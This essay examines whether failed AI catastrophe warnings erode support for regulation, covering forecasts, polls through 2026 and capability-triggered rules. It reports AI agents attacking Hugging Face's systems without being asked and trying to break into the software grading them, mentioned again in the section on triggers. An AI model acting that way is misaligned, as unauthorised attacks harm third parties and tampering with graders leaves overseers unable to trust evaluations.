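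This defence works for honest warners, but it would work just as well for an exaggerator. A person who privately believed the risk was one in a million could also say "10 per cent" and never face a decisive test. Listeners would have to judge the argument itself or check the person's smaller predictions. Kokotajlo made such predictions in 2021, when he described how AI would develop up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right about nearly everything except some dates and the wave of propaganda he predicted. One of his co-authors wrote that assessment, but it lists his errors, and anyone can compare the original predictions with what happened.

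Warnings without a date avoid the problem with *AI 2027* but create another. Yudkowsky has criticised the practice of forecasting when superhuman AI will arrive. This may be intellectually honest, since he thinks nobody knows, but it also means that no year will ever count against him, and people are entitled to be suspicious of a predicted disaster that can always be postponed.

Some defenders of the warnings concede that their side has made mistakes. In 2023 one policy group proposed strict duties for developers of any model trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that level, and nothing terrible followed. The proposal implied an estimate of the danger that now looks too high, though it was not a failed prediction. Fringe campaigners have even treated models of that size as a threat to human survival, and companies and researchers may share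 the blame for such claims if the public doesn't distinguish them from the campaigners. Some defenders also accept that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by the mid-2030s, it will be fair to say that they cried wolf.

Events in 2026 gave people warning about AI better evidence than before. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. Amodei says some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents also tried to break into the software grading their performance. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

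These incidents confirm that agents can act far outside their instructions, in groups and against real targets, which sceptics had often treated as science fiction. They are far from confirming a forecast of extinction, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Alberto notes that one can also blame ordinary negligence by the companies. But the warnings always included careless companies, and a restriction on developers would respond to negligence as much as to AI that disobeys instructions.

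### Why people suspect a company that warns

Unlike a tornado forecaster, an AI company that warns about AI is describing a product it sells, and people have opposite reasons to distrust what it says.

Some suspect the AI industry of overstating the danger because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. VICE called the alarm a kind of selling point, and reported investor Michael Burry's argument that a slowdown would protect the biggest firms by making it harder for smaller ones to catch up. When Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft of the documents needed to sell its shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Some therefore saw the essay as marketing. Similarly, suppliers with repairs to sell were among those who exaggerated the threat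 of Y2K.

Others suspect the company of understating the danger so that it can carry on building. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had warned of the risks in an earlier essay and then essentially affirmed his commitment to the race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. But it calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small". The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible.

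If the company raises its estimate of the danger, the first group takes the warning as advertising and the second asks why the company hasn't stopped. If it lowers the estimate, the second group takes the change as an excuse. Better forecasting would not settle this dispute about the company's motives, as it would not have settled the one about the World Health Organization's in 2009.

A financial interest does not make a warning false, and some of Anthropic's actions are hard to explain as advertising alone. Before any law required it, the company agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which could expose embarrassing failures. But a leading company can gain from rules that bind everybody, so even a risky commitment could be self-interested. Suspicion can also do harm. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* argues that constant accusations of "regulatory capture",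 the use of regulation to benefit the regulated firms, kept many policymakers from seeing what the systems could do.

Independent evidence is the obvious remedy, and METR's investigation of Anthropic shows both the progress and the limits of such evidence by the end of 2026. METR saw data that almost no other outsider had seen, and Anthropic shared more than METR had expected. Anthropic then removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. It may have had sound commercial or security reasons. But METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and people who already distrusted Anthropic's warnings still had to trust the company's decision about what to publish.

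## Would failed AI warnings reduce support for restricting AI?

Support for regulating AI did not fall between 2023 and the summer of 2026, although warnings about AI multiplied. This is weak evidence about the effect of failed warnings, because hardly any of the predicted dates had passed. But experiments suggest that people's views on AI policy depend very little on any one forecast. If so, less support would be lost when a forecast fails.

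### Forecasts with different dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast affects people's responses. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

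*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that reading a forecast made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology. Forecasts with nearer dates generally didn't worry people more than those with distant dates. The forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining.

UC Merced's news release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The release also claims that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent date. That is plausible, but the three forecasts may also have had similar effects, with only one happening to reach statistical significance.

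The experiment could have missed a modest effect on policy views. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

If predicting a near date doesn't raise support for a policy, there is no extra support to lose when the date passes. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", and such beliefs may change as little after a failed forecast as after an alarming one. A failed date could still lower trust in the forecasters, so someone who privately expects AI to transform work around 2040 would risk that trust for little gain by telling the public 2028.

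Nobody in the experiment saw a forecast fail. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the experts, and that their survey can't track how a person's views change. The forecasts were also about jobs, and none of the policies would have restricted the training of dangerous models. People might be unmoved by a predicted date for automation and still react strongly to one for human extinction.

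No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI forecast fails. Menon and Zhang's participants would be good subjects for one, because the earliest of the three forecast dates is about to pass. In January 2027, researchers could remind half of the 2026 group of what they had read, then compare the two halves' trust in experts and support for regulation.

### Extinction stories and present harms

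Critics of extinction warnings also worry that such warnings distract people. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess risks, quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Gary Marcus similarly complained that the warnings draw attention away from fraud, misinformation and faked pornography.

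Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

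The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distracted people from those harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Throughout, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

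Most people's reasons for wanting regulation will therefore probably survive a failed extinction forecast. Someone who wants rules because of scams or biased hiring software will still have that reason if 2030 passes without a catastrophe. But the experiments measured individual opinions after people read a few headlines, so they could not show whether ministers and journalists, who have limited time, neglect present harms when they turn their attention to extinction risk.

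Some campaigners have decided to talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. This may be good campaigning advice, but rules that protect chatbot users' mental health would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

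Warning about job losses instead of extinction would not remove the risk of crying wolf either, because job losses are much easier to check. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. If employment holds up, the warning about jobs could become the failed AI warning that most people remember.

### Polls on regulation since 2023

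Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. No pollster seems to have published answers to the same question about regulation from 2023 to late 2026.

Combining different polls would be misleading. In early June 2026, a poll for The Center Square, a news service, found that 45 per cent of registered voters thought there was too little regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of adults thought the government had done too little, in a survey that began less than two weeks later. About a fifth of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three answers offered, compared with 1 per cent in the Annenberg survey, but excluding those people closes less than half of the gap between the two results.

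Support for restricting AI was already high in 2023, when a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. These figures overstate how firm that support was, because answers depended partly on how the question was worded. In the same survey, 71 per cent supported regulation to slow AI down, but 37 per cent opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition, for a total of 108 per cent.

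In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected local officials the same questions in spring 2022 and spring 2023. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause both appeared between the two surveys, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from the warnings.

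For the years since then, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives annual figures on concern, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about regulation twice.

| Pollster | Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
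| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | – | – | 69% | 74% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | – | – | – | 65%, then 68% |

Concern about AI stayed roughly level after 2023, apart from a dip in Gallup's figures, and the desire for more regulation rose slightly if it changed at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a small increase that could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error puts the change anywhere from a two-point fall to a seven-point rise. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters preferred stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026, even if those rules made the United States somewhat less competitive.

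Overall concern stayed level between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group is the closest these polls come to evidence of weariness with warnings. But the share of that group who expected AI to lead to job losses rose slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 69 to 72 per cent, so they had evidently not stopped believing the most familiar prediction.

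In 2023, the typical respondent to a Sentience Institute survey expected artificial general intelligence within two years. That period has passed, although the survey did not define the term and some people may think it has arrived. Still, overall concern about AI was no lower in 2026 than in 2023.

The later of the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys ended on 19 July 2026, so none of these polls measured how the public responded to the warnings that September or to METR's report on how fast Anthropic was improving its AI.

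### What else changed

The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent between the two Quinnipiac University Poll surveys, which were less than a year apart. Growing fear of job losses could have increased support for regulation even if extinction warnings were becoming less persuasive.

Opposition to AI companies' data centres also grew. The share of people who opposed a new one nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, a much larger change than in views on regulation. Some of these people may just dislike having a large building near their home. Incidents in which AI systems attacked computers without authorisation could also increase support for regulation, but most of the polls were too early to show this.

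The effect of wider AI use is harder to predict. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's later survey, 63 per cent of heavy AI users said that the government had done too little, compared with 71 per cent of non-users. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who worry about it avoid it.

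Party loyalty has affected trust in the regulator more than support for regulation. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The change from a Democratic president to Donald Trump explains these shifts better than developments in AI do.

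Republican leaders have argued for fewer rules. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by the party's leadership to stop states from regulating AI, followed by an order from Trump for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Republican voters do not seem to have followed their leaders so far, since 58 per cent still thought in mid-2026 that the government had done too little.

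Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start by observing that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that whether parties take up AI as an issue will depend on who the public thinks gains and loses from it. If parties do take it up, one will have a reason to publicise every failed forecast and the other a reason to excuse it, as happened with Day Zero in Cape Town.

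Finally, when people say whether the government is doing "enough", they compare what they want with what they think it is already doing. If Congress passed a strict law, fewer people might answer "too little" even if nobody had become less willing to restrict AI. The polls can rule out a collapse in support up to mid-2026, but not a smaller loss offset by job fears or hostility to data centres.

### Why AI is an awkward case for the cry-wolf effect

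A failed warning could lead people to reject a later restriction through several steps, and AI differs from tornadoes and flu at each one. Some of these differences make a cry-wolf effect more likely.

There are very few cases to learn from in which the outcome of a warning is known. A tornado forecaster who loses trust can regain it by correctly predicting the next storm, and in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, people who had suffered disasters without warning offered more for protection afterwards. Neither correction is possible if the first real AI catastrophe is irreversible. People could learn some of the same lessons from smaller incidents if those come first.

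People often don't notice that a tornado alarm was false because nobody announces it. Critics and journalists will publicize a failed AI forecast, especially one with a year in its title. They may pay less attention to a forecast that proves too cautious, as the coverage of the AI Futures Project's revisions suggests. The public could therefore overestimate how often AI forecasts fail and how often they err in the same direction.

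The many people who warn about AI disagree about timing, so at least one of their forecasts will almost certainly fail whatever happens. A careful listener would blame only the forecaster who was wrong. If 2027 is uneventful, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which expected a long wait, would deserve more trust. But listeners may not keep track of who said what. After swine flu, Swiss respondents' doubts extended to most of the institutions in the survey and to bird flu. A failed forecast about jobs could likewise affect how people respond to a warning about biological weapons, although the evidence for the two has little in common.

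The largest difference is how much the restrictions affect the public. Evacuation and petrol rationing disrupted daily life, but ordinary people have to do almost nothing when a rule makes a company test its models before release. They can't tire of obeying the rule, and it causes them no hardship that might make them doubt the danger. Whether it lasts depends on political support rather than public compliance.

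Support for more AI regulation could fall somewhat and still be a majority. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, overstated forecasts reduced offers for protection by 8 per cent. If a failed AI forecast reduced support for more regulation by the same proportion, the 74 per cent in the Quinnipiac University Poll would become 68 per cent. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for AI, but the cry-wolf effect would have to be about four times as strong to bring support down to 50 per cent.

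However, a majority may not get the restrictions it wants if it doesn't care much about them. In 2026, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but the president was promising as little as possible. Developers care a great deal about these rules and need to persuade only a few hundred legislators, to whom they can quote any failed forecast. Most of the damage from a failed AI warning could occur among those legislators, as it did among people close to the decision after the swine flu programme of 1976, and polls of the public wouldn't detect it.

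Some restrictions would also hold back benefits to the public. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 57 per cent of respondents expected AI to be good for medical research. A long ban on more capable systems would delay any treatments those systems might find, and after several years without the predicted harm, patients might notice the delay more than the danger.

### Probabilities and scores

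A researcher who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is making a judgement, without the record of past cases that a tornado forecaster has. The number is still more informative than "could", particularly if the researcher explains what evidence would raise or lower it. Menon and Zhang's participants saw a year rather than a range of probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show whether "a one in five chance by 2030" would be more persuasive, or would seem more credible afterwards if 2030 passed without a disaster.

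Publishing scores for past forecasts would help listeners tell careful warners from careless ones, but only if the forecasts include events likely enough to test the warners' accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction next year at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. If humanity survives, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. That difference is far too small to show who was right, even though the first estimate was a hundred times the second. Suppose they also give chances of 80 and 30 per cent that AI will complete a specified week-long programming job by December. If it does, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49, and a few dozen results like that would help show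 who is more accurate.

People who warn about AI should publish short-term predictions that follow from the same reasoning as their long-term fears. If those predictions repeatedly fail, that would be a good reason to discount their warnings. Accurate predictions would not prove them right about extinction, since someone can understand programming benchmarks and still be wrong about whether an AI could or would destroy humanity. Someone else should choose the questions, because forecasters can improve their scores by answering only easy ones.

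### Rules triggered by capabilities

Legislators can avoid the argument about dates by writing a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a specific capability. For example, a law could require much stricter security once a model can break into a well-defended network without help. If progress is slower than expected, nobody has to follow the rule before the danger exists. People who expect human-level AI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 could support the same law now.

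Cape Town used a dam level as this kind of trigger, and Day Zero was only the projected date the dams would reach it. The city might have kept more credibility by publicising the level without the date.

There is some evidence that voters would like such rules. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a government-designed test to ensure that AI models are safe. But support may weaken once voters know what would happen to a popular product that fails the test.

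Choosing a trigger for AI restrictions is also harder than reading a dam gauge. The trigger proposed in 2023, the number of operations used to train a model, would have caught harmless models. Testing what a model can do is better but still imperfect. AI agents have already tried to break into their grading software, so regulators can't assume test results are reliable. Regulators would also need access to models that companies have not released, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the public might see only part of the evidence.

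Even a perfect test could leave the government too little time to act. Suppose that a model passes the test twelve months before a successor becomes dangerous, and that the government needs eighteen months to write detailed rules, hire inspectors and secure data centres. The restriction would take effect six months after the successor becomes dangerous. If AI starts to improve twice as fast after the test, the successor would become dangerous in six months, and the restriction would be a year late.

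Setting the trigger lower would gain time but bring back false alarms, because the restrictions would apply to more models that prove harmless. Under the cost-loss rule, this may well be worthwhile if the disaster is irreversible. Developers would still cite each harmless model as evidence that the regulator had raised a false alarm.

The other answer is to do the slow work in advance. A government can pass the law, train inspectors and rehearse a shutdown before anything triggers the restriction. People objected to stockpiling swine flu vaccine in 1976 because the danger could outpace the response, and the same objection applies to fast-improving AI. But trained inspectors could at least start work on the day a model triggered the restriction.

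Britain's second evacuation scheme also had a trigger, but ministers could start it early, in June 1940, because the collapse of the French army had made the danger obvious. If the first unmistakable sign of danger from an AI system is the catastrophe itself, governments will have no such warning. People who think this is likely have good reason to want restrictions now, even at the risk of a false alarm.
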